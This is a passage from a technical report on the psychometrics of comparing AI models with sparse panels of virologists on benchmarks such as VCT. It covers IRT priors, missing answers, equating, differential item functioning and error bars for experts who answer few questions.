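Shrinkage is sensible if the expert comes from the population that the prior describes. If C belonged to a weaker group, with an average of −1, C's estimate would be 0.33. In a stronger group, with an average of +1, it would be about 1.7. The AI model's estimate of 0.43 lies between these, so whether C ranks above the model depends on the choice of group.

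A prior can also make it easier for an AI model to "beat" the experts. Suppose an expert gets three of six questions with a difficulty of 2 right. The expert's estimated ability is 2.0 without a prior and about 1.2 with a standard normal one. An AI model with an estimate of 1.5 would rank behind this expert without the prior and ahead with it, on the same answers. The prior would hardly shrink the AI model's own estimate, because the model answers hundreds of questions. A percentile based on shrunken estimates therefore tends to be too high for an AI model that is better than the average expert.

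Some methods give finite estimates without assuming how ability is distributed in a population. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of these, Warm's weighted likelihood, for language models that have answered a whole benchmark. For C, Warm's method has the same effect as adding half a right answer and half a wrong one, which gives an ability of 2.6 with a standard error of 1.9, so C could be well below the AI model or far above it. While a test is in progress and a language model has answered only a few questions, the paper uses a prior instead, because Warm's method tends to become unstable with so few answers. Most experts in a sparse baseline also answer only a few questions.

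### When evaluators can ignore the blanks

An analyst can safely leave unanswered items out of the likelihood only under certain conditions, which the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976. The main one is that the answers are "missing at random", meaning that, given the answers on record, the chance of a blank doesn't depend on whether the missing answer would have been right. Whatever determines which answers are missing must also be separate from the abilities and difficulties the analyst is estimating. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* (Mislevy and Wu, 1996) works out what these conditions imply for tests with alternate forms, targeted or adaptive questions, time limits, omitted answers and a choice of tasks.

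The conditions hold if a computer assigns questions to experts at random. They also hold for an adaptive test that chooses each question based on the expert's previous answers, because those answers are recorded. Assigning questions by specialty is riskier. If virologists in one field are stronger on average than those in another, the analysis needs to include the field, or it will underestimate both the stronger group's skill and the difficulty of their questions. Including the field still isn't enough if experts do better in their own specialty than their general ability predicts, and that advantage is the reason for tailoring the questions.

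People who can skip questions usually skip the ones they would get wrong. Pohl and Becker (2020) simulated the effect of this in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, using 3,000 people and 32 items that followed the Rasch model. They deleted 30% of the answers and measured the resulting error in estimated average ability, in logits.

| Which answers were missing | Error if the analyst ignores blanks | Error if the analyst marks blanks wrong |
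|---|---|---|
| A random 30% | 0.00 | −0.74 |
| Wrong answers three times as often as right ones | +0.45 | −0.38 |
| Only wrong answers | +0.96 | 0.00 |

An error of 0.96 logits makes a person with a 50% chance of answering a typical question correctly appear to have a 72% chance. Pohl and Becker also tried a method that estimates each person's tendency to skip, but it did almost as badly, with errors of 0.44 and 0.93 in the last two cases. The method works well when a person's general tendency to skip causes the blanks, but ignoring the blanks also does little harm then. They found nothing in the data that could distinguish this situation from one where ignoring the blanks is harmful.

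Ignoring skipped questions is likely to overstate the experts' ability and make the baseline harder for an AI model to beat. Marking them wrong usually has the opposite effect. SecureBio's blanks may include both questions an expert never saw and questions an expert gave up on. These need different treatment, so it is important to record which is which.

Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993), in *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams*, asked examinees to choose among several questions and then had them answer all of them, which provided the answers that would be missing if examinees answered only the questions they chose. They concluded that a test can offer a choice and still be fair only when the choice is unnecessary. An expert baseline that lets virologists pick their questions has the same problem, and nobody has had the virologists answer the questions they skipped.

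### One ability or several

All the formulas so far assume that one number describes a test-taker's ability on every question. This doesn't fit specialists well. Suppose a virologist has an ability of 1 on the one-fifth of a test that covers their field and −1 on the rest, and every question has a difficulty of 0. If the virologist answers only the questions in their field, a single scale gives them an ability of 1 outside it too, and predicts a score of 73% on the whole test. Their true expected score is 36%.

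Multidimensional IRT gives each test-taker several abilities. With two, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the amounts by which the item draws on each ability and *d* sets its overall difficulty. In this version, strength in one area can make up for weakness in the other. Non-compensatory versions require enough of both, which may suit a laboratory problem that needs knowledge of a virus and skill with a technique.

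These models need much more data. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimation of Item Parameters* simulated a multidimensional graded response model and found that accuracy improved most when the sample grew from 500 to 1,000 people. *A Monte Carlo study of IRTree models' ability to recover item parameters* cites a suggested minimum of 1,000 for non-compensatory models. *HBMIRT*, which presents software for small samples, notes that Bayesian methods with hierarchical priors can fit multidimensional models to much smaller groups. These priors use all the answers to estimate how much people or items vary, then pull uncertain estimates towards the average.

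If no virologist answers questions from both of two fields, the answers contain no direct information about whether people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. The analyst then has to rely on a prior, which is an assumption and can't replace the missing answers.

When the questions measure several abilities, "higher ability than every expert" is also ambiguous until the evaluator chooses a field or decides how much each field counts.

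### How many experts the models need

Linacre recommends about 30 people to estimate an item's difficulty to within one logit with 95% confidence, 100 for half a logit, and 250 when the stakes are high. Because the Rasch model treats people and items symmetrically, the same numbers apply to questions per person, so estimating an expert's ability to within one logit takes about 30 well-matched questions. That is still a wide margin, since one logit is the difference between a 50% and a 73% chance of a correct answer.

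Other recommendations are stricter. *The stability of IRT parameters under several test equating conditions* found that with samples of 25 or 50 people the calculation was particularly likely not to reach a solution, and that estimating difficulties and abilities with acceptable error required at least 500. For the graded response model, *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements* cites the COSMIN guidelines, a set of standards for health questionnaires, which recommend 1,000. The figures differ partly because the studies use different models and standards of accuracy. *Sample-Size Planning in Item-Response Theory* therefore advises researchers to simulate their own design before collecting data. In *Example 1*, Schroeders and Gnambs (2024) do this for a Rasch test of 30 items in two overlapping versions, and the smallest sample they try is 100.

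Expert panels are much smaller, and sparse assignment leaves even fewer people per question. If forty virologists each answered 36 of the 322 VCT questions, there would be 1,440 answers, or between four and five per question. At an average score of 22%, a typical question would get about one right answer. Linacre's rule of thumb calls for at least eight right and eight wrong answers per question, which at that score would take about 36 virologists per question.

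Estimates of ability can still be accurate when item difficulties are uncertain, because errors on different items partly cancel out. Lunz and Bergstrom (1995), in *Item Recalibration and Stability*, re-estimated item difficulties from groups of 30, 50 and 100 candidates. The difficulties were unstable, but no candidate's ability estimate changed by more than its standard error of 0.3 logits. A standard error that small requires at least 45 right-or-wrong answers per person, so the result is reassuring for experts who answered a large part of a test. For an expert who answered only two or six questions, there are too few difficulty errors to cancel out.

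With a few dozen experts, the data can support little more than a Rasch model with a prior. The model would be worth fitting mainly because its wide margins of error show how uncertain the ability estimates are for many of the experts. Estimating a separate discrimination for every question, or a separate ability for every specialty, would mostly fit noise.

### Studies that use language models as the test-takers

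Evaluators can run thousands of language models on a full test, and most recent IRT work in AI takes roughly this approach. Li and colleagues took the answers of more than 3,000 language models to five benchmarks from a public leaderboard, keeping only the language models that had answered every item. They fitted the three-parameter model to 90% of these and tested the method on the rest. Knowing the items' properties let them choose the most informative questions for each language model during the test, so they needed only 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, 41 of the 5,600 items gave an ability estimate that was on average within 0.157 of the estimate from the full set.

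The resulting order differed somewhat from a ranking by percentage correct. Between 23% and 31% of the language models moved by more than ten places, though that is a small shift in a list of 3,000. More usefully for expert baselines, about forty well-chosen questions can be enough to place a test-taker if someone has already calibrated them on a large group.

More flexible item response models don't always fit language models well. Li and colleagues recalculated the fit of tinyBenchmarks, an earlier project that estimated up to 15 abilities from only 395 language models, and found it poor on all five benchmarks. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the one-, two- and three-parameter models on MGSM, which contains school mathematics problems in several languages, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. On the English version of MGSM, the error fell from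 0.420 with one parameter to 0.383 with two, but only to 0.381 with three. The researchers then fitted each item response model to 80% of the language models and predicted the results of the rest. The one-parameter model did about as well as before, while the two larger ones still had a large upward bias on MMLU. Extra parameters can cause trouble even with complete data, so they are a poor choice for an expert matrix with half its entries missing.

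Takayama and Shimizu point out that even the number of distinct language models is often small compared with the number of items, and that asking the same model again doesn't create a new test-taker. SecureBio's ten or more runs per AI model therefore make that model's score more precise but do little to establish how difficult the questions are. Related models may also make the same mistakes, so a hundred versions of a few original models provide less information than a hundred independent test-takers. When Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two leaderboards, they found that estimated abilities shifted systematically with how each leaderboard ran the test. Estimates for an expert and an AI model could likewise differ because the two took the test under different conditions.

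The question difficulties in all these studies come from language models, so an evaluator who used them to score experts would have to assume that people find the same questions hard. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) instead built a Rasch scale from people's answers to questions about computers and mobile devices, then placed language models on it. On the computer questions, people chose the lowest of four response categories 21.5% of the time, and the language models chose it 0.18% of the time. A test designer who saw only the language models' answers would have merged the two lowest categories, but the human answers supported keeping them separate.

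## Equating, common questions, and whether people and models find the same questions hard

Testing companies have long had to compare people who answered different questions. The SAT, an American university admissions test, comes in many versions, called forms, and a 650 on one form is supposed to mean the same as a 650 on another. Testing specialists use equating to adjust scores from different forms so that they are interchangeable. In a sparse expert baseline, each expert's set of questions is in effect a separate form, and the AI model took the longest one.

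### Equating and weaker kinds of linking

Linking means relating scores on one test to scores on another. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes equating as the strongest kind. When two forms of a test are equated, a score from one can replace a score from the other for any purpose. A concordance, such as the table that matches SAT and ACT scores, is weaker. It aligns tests with similar but different content, and it may hold only for the group of people whose scores were used to build it. A prediction gives the best guess of someone's score on a test they didn't take. It works in only one direction, because the best guess is usually closer to the average than the score it starts from.

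Lord's definition of equating is the strictest. *IRT Equating Methods* (Cook and Eignor, 1991) quotes him as saying that scores are equated only if "it is a matter of indifference to each examinee" which test they take. Suppose one form has two questions and another has a hundred, with the same average difficulty. A weak expert should prefer the short form because it offers a fair chance of a perfect score, while a strong expert should prefer the long one because luck matters less. No conversion of scores could make both of them indifferent. Lord concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody can equate observed scores on tests of different difficulty, although testing companies routinely equate forms that are nearly alike.

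Moses lists six requirements for equating, which build on work by Lord, Dorans and Holland, and Kolen and Brennan. Real tests rarely meet all six perfectly, but a tailored expert baseline falls far short of most of them.

| Requirement | Meaning | Does a tailored expert baseline meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | The forms measure the same knowledge or skill. | Doubtful, because different specialties may need different knowledge. |
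| Same conditions | Everyone has the same instructions, time and aids. | Perhaps among experts, but hardly between experts and AI models. |
| Equal and high reliability | Scores on both forms depend little on luck, and to the same degree. | No, because some experts answer far fewer questions than others. |
| Equity | Nobody, at any level of ability, has a reason to prefer one form. | No, because experts would prefer questions from their own field. |
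| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group's answers the analyst uses. | Unknown, and doubtful if the groups are people and AI models. |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other form and back returns the original. | Yes, if the analyst chooses a suitable formula. |

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers. Suppose the full set of 322 VCT questions had a reliability of 0.95. The standard formula for shortening a test would then give a selection of 36 questions a reliability of 0.68, and scores on it would correlate at about 0.80 with scores on a separate full-length test. Moses reports that Dorans and a colleague recommend a correlation of at least 0.866 even for a concordance, because at that level knowing one score halves the uncertainty about the other. An expert would have to answer about 64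 questions to reach that correlation.

The requirement of equal reliability follows from Lord's definition, as the weak and strong experts' preferences show. But *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary from the Rasch school, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement and notes that Lord's list leaves it out.

Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, turned population invariance into a check on whether two tests can be equated. The analyst calculates the conversion between the tests separately for several groups and measures how much the conversions differ. For an expert baseline, the important groups are people and AI models, because many methods of filling the gaps in the matrix assume that a conversion based on one group also holds for the other.

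### Three ways to connect two forms

Testing companies collect data in one of three ways to tell whether a higher-scoring group is more able or just took an easier version of the test.

- **Single group.** The same people take both forms, so any difference in the average comes from the forms. This works with fairly small samples, but everyone has to answer twice as many questions and may tire.
- **Equivalent groups.** The company assigns the forms at random, so the groups should be about equally able. This takes more people. If abilities have a standard deviation of one logit and 20 experts take each form, the groups' average abilities will typically differ by about 0.3 logits through chance alone.
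- **Anchor items.** Different groups take different forms that share some questions, the anchor items. If one group does better on the shared questions, it is abler, and the analyst can allow for that when comparing the rest of the two forms.

Anchor items are the most practical choice when the groups differ. Moses gives a long-standing rule that there should be at least 20 of them, or 20% of the test, and that their content and average difficulty should be similar to those of the whole test. For an expert who answers 36 questions, 20 anchor items would be more than half of the questions.

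Testing companies also have far more people per question than a sparse expert baseline, which might have four or five. When Cook and Eignor described the SAT's use of the three-parameter model, 2,500 to 3,000 people typically answered each question. *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a simulation based on Cambridge examinations, tried samples as small as 50, with 18% to 40% of the test in common.

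A tailored baseline follows none of the three designs, because each expert answers questions in their own specialty, and experts may share questions only because their specialties overlap.

### Mean-sigma linking

When an analyst fits an IRT model separately to two groups, each set of results has its own zero and unit. Mean-sigma linking converts one scale to the other by matching the mean and standard deviation of the anchor items' difficulties. Cook and Eignor work through an example with three anchor items.

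| Anchor item | Difficulty on scale A | Difficulty on scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 0.06 | −0.51 |
| 3 | −0.32 | −1.08 |
| Mean | 0.32 | −0.12 |
| Standard deviation | 0.655 | 0.983 |

1. Divide the standard deviations to get the slope, 0.983 / 0.655 = 1.50.
2. Find the intercept that makes the means agree, −0.12 − 1.50 × 0.32 = −0.60.
3. Convert every difficulty and ability on scale A, including those of items that only one group saw, with

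value on scale B = 1.50 × (value on scale A) − 0.60.

Someone with an ability of 1.0 on scale A has an ability of 0.90 on scale B. The analyst also has to divide each item's discrimination by 1.50 so that the predicted chances of a right answer stay the same. In the Rasch model both scales already have the same unit, so the analyst only needs to add a constant. Here the constant would be −0.12 − 0.32 = −0.44, and the same person would have an ability of 0.56 on scale B.

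A small expert panel can distort the slope. Suppose item difficulties have a true standard deviation of 1 for both people and AI models, but so few experts answered each item that every difficulty estimated from their answers has a standard error of about 1. These errors increase the standard deviation of the experts' estimated item difficulties to about 1.4. The slope for converting the experts' scale to the AI models' scale is then about 0.7 instead of 1. The conversion places an expert who is two logits above the average item only 1.4 logits above it, while the AI models' positions stay the same. This makes the best experts look weaker than they are, which is another reason to prefer the Rasch model and its simple shift.

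*Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory* (Stocking and Lord, 1983) introduced an alternative that uses more information about each item. Each group's estimated item properties give an expected total score on the anchor items at any ability. Plotting this score against ability gives a characteristic curve for each group, and the method chooses the slope and intercept that bring the two curves closest together.

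An analyst can also fit all the answers at once, which puts everyone on one scale without a separate conversion. This suits a baseline with many missing answers because most equating methods, as *Equitable Test Equating* points out, need every candidate to have answered every item. But it works only if shared questions link all the experts, directly or through other experts.

### Experts and items as a network

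We can draw a dot for every expert and every item, and a line from each expert to each item they answered. In the earlier example, if we leave out the AI model, expert A has lines only to items 1 to 6 and experts B and C only to items 7 to 12, so the network is in two separate pieces.

The Rasch model uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so we can add five logits to the abilities of B and C and to the difficulties of items 7 to 12, or subtract five from all of them, without changing the predicted chance of any answer. A's 67% and B's 50% therefore fit equally well whether B is much better than A or much worse. Adding a thousand more experts to each piece wouldn't help, because we still couldn't tell from their answers whether the experts were able or the items were easy.

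This problem may not show in the software's output. If the analyst uses a prior that treats all the experts as members of one population, the program will place both pieces on one scale and report ability estimates that look normal. It does so by assuming that experts in the two specialties are equally able on average, as if someone had assigned the questions at random.

If C also answered item 6, that single answer would link all the experts through chains of shared questions, but the comparison between A and B would depend on A's and C's answers to that one item. A useful link needs many such answers. If five experts from each group answer every shared question and get about half of them right, the link between the groups has a standard error of about 1.3 logits with one shared question and 0.4 with ten. Both figures assume that the analyst already knows everyone's ability within each group.

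### AI models as the link between experts

AI models answer every question, so their answers can connect experts who have no questions in common. An evaluator can estimate each question's difficulty from many AI models' answers, hold those difficulties fixed, and then estimate each expert's ability. This method is appealing because it costs little and needs no more of the experts' time.

As *IRT Equating using mirt* explains, all linking through common items assumes that an item's properties are the same whichever group the analyst estimates them from, apart from the change of scale and ordinary estimation error. The differences in difficulty between items therefore have to be the same for people and AI models, but the two groups don't need to be equally able. If people find every item one logit harder than AI models do, that is just a difference in ability and doesn't affect the linking.

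Suppose the example's difficulties of −1 and +1 were estimated from AI models' answers, but the hard items are actually one unit easier for people, at 0. Expert B got half of the hard items right, so B's estimated ability equals the difficulty of those items. Using the difficulty for people lowers B's estimate from 1.0 to 0.0, even though B's answers are the same, and B goes from 0.57 ahead of the AI model to 0.43 behind it.

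The answers can show only that the gap between easy and hard items is one logit for people and two for AI models. The analyst could therefore leave the hard items at +1 and raise the easy ones to 0 for people instead. B would then stay at 1.0, while A would rise from −0.31 to 0.69 and overtake the AI model. Whether B falls or A rises depends on which items the analyst treats as unchanged.

Expected scores on the whole test don't depend on this choice. The table shows how many of the 12 items each expert would probably get right, given their actual answers and how much harder people find the hard items than the easy ones. The AI model got 7 right.

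| Gap for people | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 logits, the same as for AI models | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| 1 logit | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| No gap | 8.0 | 6.0 |

If the gap for people is one logit, B has a higher expected score than the AI model, even under the description that puts B behind in ability. If the gap is below about 0.7 logits, the model has the higher expected score. A difference in "ability" between an expert and an AI model is therefore hard to interpret when different items are hard for each, and an expected score on a stated set of questions is easier to defend. But the evaluator still needs to know the gap for people, and in this example no person answered both kinds of item.

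### Detecting differential item functioning

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. A group can also have a lower average score because it is less able, so every method of detecting DIF has to compare people and AI models of similar ability.

The Mantel-Haenszel method does this by sorting test-takers into bands by total score. Suppose each band contains ten people and ten AI models, with these results on one item:

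| Band | People who got it right | AI models that got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Low total score | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| High total score | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the low band, the odds of a right answer are 4 to 6 for people and 2 to 8 for AI models, so the odds ratio is (4 × 8) / (6 × 2) = 2.67. The high band gives the same ratio. In general the method combines the bands with

odds ratio = Σ(*AD* / *N*) / Σ(*BC* / *N*),

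where *A* and *B* are the numbers of people who got the item right and wrong, *C* and *D* are the same numbers for AI models, and *N* is the total in the band. A ratio of 1 means no DIF. The natural logarithm of 2.67 is 0.98, so this item is about one logit easier for people than for equally able AI models.

The method is hard to apply to a sparse baseline, because experts who answered different questions don't have comparable total scores. It also fails when every AI model outscores every expert, because no score band then contains both. Adding weaker models would fill the bands, but the evaluator would then have to assume that the strongest models find the same questions hard as the weaker ones do.

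Logistic regression replaces the bands with an estimate of ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) uses it to compare stronger and weaker students on exam questions written by a language model, and flags two items, with log-odds shifts of 3.45 and 76.61. If the second shift were real, the odds would be more than a billion billion times higher in one group. More likely, the data were too sparse to produce a reliable estimate.

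An analyst can also estimate item difficulties separately for people and AI models, use a set of stable anchor items to put them on one scale, and test whether the remaining items differ in difficulty between the two groups. The test is weak with a small panel. If five experts answer an item and their average score is 22%, the standard error of its difficulty is about 1.1 logits, even if the analyst knows their abilities. A test at the usual 5% level would miss a real one-logit difference about 85% of the time. Reducing that miss rate to 20% would require about 46 experts per item. Across all 322 VCT questions, the test would also flag about 16 items with no real difference, unless the analyst corrected for the number of tests.

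Finding no significant DIF in a small panel is therefore poor evidence that there isn't any. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) likewise notes that smaller groups of students often have too few members for a traditional analysis. It used language models to predict DIF from the wording of 42,180 school test items and found that many of the words associated with DIF belonged to minor topics the test covered on purpose. DIF between experts and AI models may also come from something the test is meant to measure, such as reading a laboratory image. Deleting every item with DIF could then make the linking easier by removing part of the skill being tested.

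### Do people and AI models find the same questions hard?

No published study seems to have compared how difficult individual hard biology questions are for AI models and for specialists. The closest evidence comes from school tests, surveys and mathematics problems. It suggests that the order of difficulty is partly the same for models and people, but that the gaps in difficulty between questions often differ.

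*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models' answers to 15 fraction problems with those of 536 middle-school students. The researchers asked the models to answer as a typical student would, then fitted a one-parameter IRT model to each set of answers. The item difficulties estimated from the answers of Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning on had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with those estimated from the students' answers, and the typical error was 6.3 logits. When the researchers told Gemini which skills each imaginary student had mastered, the correlation rose to 0.86–0.90 and the error fell to 0.9–1.3 logits.

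Even in their strongest case, the remaining error is about as large as the shift that moved expert B. The remedy also helps little with an expert baseline, where the AI model has to answer as well as it can rather than imitate someone with gaps in their knowledge. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3.5's item difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those for people but a typical error of 1.9 logits, on items whose difficulties covered a range of only four. Part of that error may be a uniform shift, which would be harmless for linking, but the high correlation alone doesn't show that the distances between item difficulties are right.

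Results for reading and history questions were weaker. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) compared the probability that AI models gave to the correct answer with the share of people who chose it. The correlations varied widely between sets of questions. In one of the two analyses, the correlations for the best set ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across AI models. On some other questions, the AI models were more confident when people found the question harder.

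*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* directly compares, in logits, how hard the same questions were for people and for a language model. Its Rasch scale came from the responses of 6,245 Korean adults, and the language model answered as 1,300 invented people. The question about scanning for malware, asked once for computers and once for mobile devices, was 1.8 logits harder for the language model than for the adults, relative to the other questions. But the questions were self-ratings of skill, with no right answers, and the study used only one language model.

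Studies with more AI models often lack answers from people. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. These estimates also predicted which questions newer models from another family would find hard, so difficulty carries over between AI models. The estimates had little or no correlation with most measures of difficulty for people, such as school grade and expert ratings. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on a mathematics benchmark. *RIDE* (2025) found a correlation of −0.52 between people's difficulty ratings of mathematics problems and AI models' accuracy on them. Ratings and answer lengths are only rough substitutes for people's results, so some of the disagreement may come from poor measures of human difficulty.

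A question's difficulty can change even when the test-takers stay the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* gave about a hundred language models the same questions in several languages, using the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors. On average, 48.3% of the remaining school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, as did 31.8% of the broader multiple-choice questions. The average shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits, respectively. Difficulty was still the most stable of the three item properties. If translation alone can shift so many items this much for the same AI models, it would be surprising if the differences in difficulty between questions were the same for AI models and virologists.

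The harm this does depends on which questions differ in difficulty between people and AI models. Suppose difficulties for each group have a standard deviation of one logit and the two sets correlate at 0.5. A question's difficulty then typically differs by about one logit between the groups. If these differences are scattered at random, they add an error of only 0.17 logits for an expert who answers 36 questions, but 0.7 for an expert who answers two. If they follow topics or question types, they don't cancel out, because a specialist's questions may all be harder, or all easier, for people than for models.

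A small panel can at least check for this in large classes of questions. About two thirds of the VCT questions have an image. If forty virologists each answered 36 questions in that proportion, they would give about 990 answers to questions with an image and 450 to the rest. At an average score of 22%, the standard error of the difference in human difficulty between the two classes would be about 0.14 logits, or somewhat more if questions within each class vary a lot in difficulty. The evaluator could then easily see whether images added one logit more difficulty for AI models than for virologists, but would learn almost nothing about any single question.

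## How far luck decides an expert's score when there are few questions

An expert who answered only a handful of questions could score far above or below their real level by luck, even if every question were equally hard for everyone. Equating can correct for one expert getting harder questions than another, but not for this luck.

### Attempt error and item error

A test-taker's score varies by chance for two reasons. First, the same person or AI model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. This is called attempt error, or run error when a model repeats the whole test. Second, the score might have been different with another, equally suitable set of questions, which is called item error. Claims about a whole profession are also subject to chance in which experts were chosen.

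Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two errors for a test of *n* items with *K* attempts at each:

variance of the average score = (V_items + V_attempts / *K*) / *n*.

V_items measures how much the chance of success differs between items, and V_attempts measures how much results vary when someone repeats the same item. Repeating the test reduces only V_attempts. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items, so V_items is 1/12 and V_attempts is 1/6. A second attempt at every item cuts the score's variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

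SecureBio runs each AI model at least ten times, while an expert answers each question once. Asking the expert again wouldn't help much. People can't completely forget their earlier thoughts, so their second attempt isn't independent of the first (Wang, 2025, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*).

SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score on the 322 VCT items as 52.0% ± 0.3% without defining the ±, but it almost certainly covers run error alone. At a score of 52%, V_items and V_attempts add up to 0.52 × 0.48, or 0.25. With ten runs, a standard error covering both item and run error would be at least √(0.25 / 3,220), or 0.9 points. Getting it down to 0.3 would take more than 80 runs, even if the model had the same chance of getting every item right. The WCB margins also suggest that SecureBio counts only run error. They are 0.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 3.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro on the same 96 questions.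 Item error would be similar for both models, but run error could easily differ, for example if SecureBio ran one of them fewer times.

The choice of questions could add a standard error of up to √(0.25 / 322), or 2.8 points, on VCT and about 5 points on WCB. The true figure for VCT is probably near that maximum. If the ± is a standard error over ten runs, the model's score varied by only about one point from run to run, so it got nearly the same questions right each time. Most of the 0.25 is then V_items, and the standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.6 points. Some developers report only the text questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* used 107 of them, which raises the maximum to 4.8 points.

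Whether item error matters depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). Item error affects only generalized accuracy, so two AI models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang gives a driving test with published questions and a famous open problem as cases where run error is enough, because people care about those exact questions. The 322 virology questions matter only as a sample of such questions, so the interval for a claim about skill in virology should include item error. Wang calls intervals that leave it out incorrect.

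In a matched comparison, an easy set of items raises both the expert's score and the AI model's, so part of the item error cancels out, whereas none of it cancels in a raw comparison between different sets of items. Even so, 2.8 points is small compared with the 30-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the average virologist, and with the uncertainty in most experts' scores.

### True spread and observed spread

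The table shows how much luck alone moves the score of an expert who has a 22% chance of getting any given question right. It covers attempt error and item error together, because the expert tries each question once.

| Items answered | Standard deviation from chance |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29 points |
| 5 | 19 points |
| 10 | 13 points |
| 36 | 7 points |
| 322 | 2 points |

Chance makes a panel look more varied than it is. Suppose that each expert answers ten items and that the scores have a mean of 22% and a standard deviation of 17 points. The variances add up:

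observed variance = true variance + variance from chance.

The true variance is therefore 17² − 13.1², which gives a true standard deviation of about 11 points. An AI model that scores 44% is 1.3 observed standard deviations above the mean, around the 90th percentile if the scores follow a bell curve. Using the true standard deviation, the same score is two standard deviations above the mean, around the 98th percentile. A skewed curve that can't go below zero is more realistic for such low scores and gives a similar rise, from about the 88th percentile to the 96th.

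Most of the experts who outscored this model were therefore lucky. The best guess for the true accuracy of an expert who got five of the ten questions right is about 33%, well below the model's 44%. For an AI model worse than the average expert, the correction instead lowers the percentile, so a model at 10% would fall from about the 24th percentile to the 13th. Luck moves the observed percentile towards the middle in both cases.

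When questions are tailored to each expert, differences in difficulty between the experts' selections also widen the observed spread, and subtracting the variance from chance does not remove this effect. The correction is also imprecise for a small panel. With 30 experts, an observed spread of 17 points is compatible with a true spread of anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

### Lucky winners and unlucky losers

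A claim to beat every expert depends on the highest expert score, which is the score luck affects most. If 30 experts each have a true accuracy of 25% and answer two questions, each has a one-in-sixteen chance of getting both right. There is then an 86% chance that at least one of them scores 100%, which no model can beat.

Luck can also hide an expert who is better than the AI model. An expert with a true accuracy of 60% who answers two questions has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong and so scoring 50% or 0%. A model that scores 52% on the whole test then has the higher raw score, although the expert's true accuracy is eight percentage points higher. The table repeats both calculations for longer tests, with equally hard questions and the model's score fixed at 52%.

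| Items per expert | Chance that at least one of 30 weaker experts (true accuracy 25%) outscores the model | Chance that the model outscores one better expert (true accuracy 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 64% |
| 5 | 96% | 32% |
| 10 | 45% | 37% |
| 20 | 11% | 24% |
| 36 | 1% | 15% |

The figures don't fall steadily, because short tests allow few possible scores. An expert who answers two items must get both right to score above 52%, while an expert who answers five needs only three right, which is easier. The gaps between possible scores also make the model's percentile in the panel jump. Among experts who answer two items and have a true accuracy of 25%, more than a third will score exactly 50%, so a model that improves from 49% to 52% overtakes all of them at once.

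Once each expert answers 36 questions, experts weaker than the model almost never beat it by luck, but a better expert still loses to it about one time in seven. A panel can therefore have enough answers per person for a strong model to come first, but too few to show that the model is better than every expert.

### Error bars for a few answers

The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages of many answers behave. Miller recommends it for AI evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it is unreliable with fewer than a few hundred. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, for which they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even with 100 questions, the usual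 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

The interval fails for an expert who gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so two correct answers out of two would imply that the expert never makes mistakes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which contains the true accuracies compatible with the observed score.

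| Expert's result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 right | 100% to 100% | 34% to 100% |
| 1 of 10 right | −9% to 29% | 2% to 40% |
| 8 of 36 right | 9% to 36% | 12% to 38% |

If an expert answers two out of two questions correctly, a Bayesian interval that treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand runs from 29% to 99%. By either method, the expert could be much worse or much better than a model that scores 52%.

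These intervals assume that the items are independent, which may not be true if several of them come from one source. Miller calculated clustered standard errors, which allow for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. VCT's questions are also grouped, because each contributor wrote several. An expert's tailored selection may come from only a few of these contributors, which makes clustering hard to correct for. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that clustered standard errors are too small when there are few sources.

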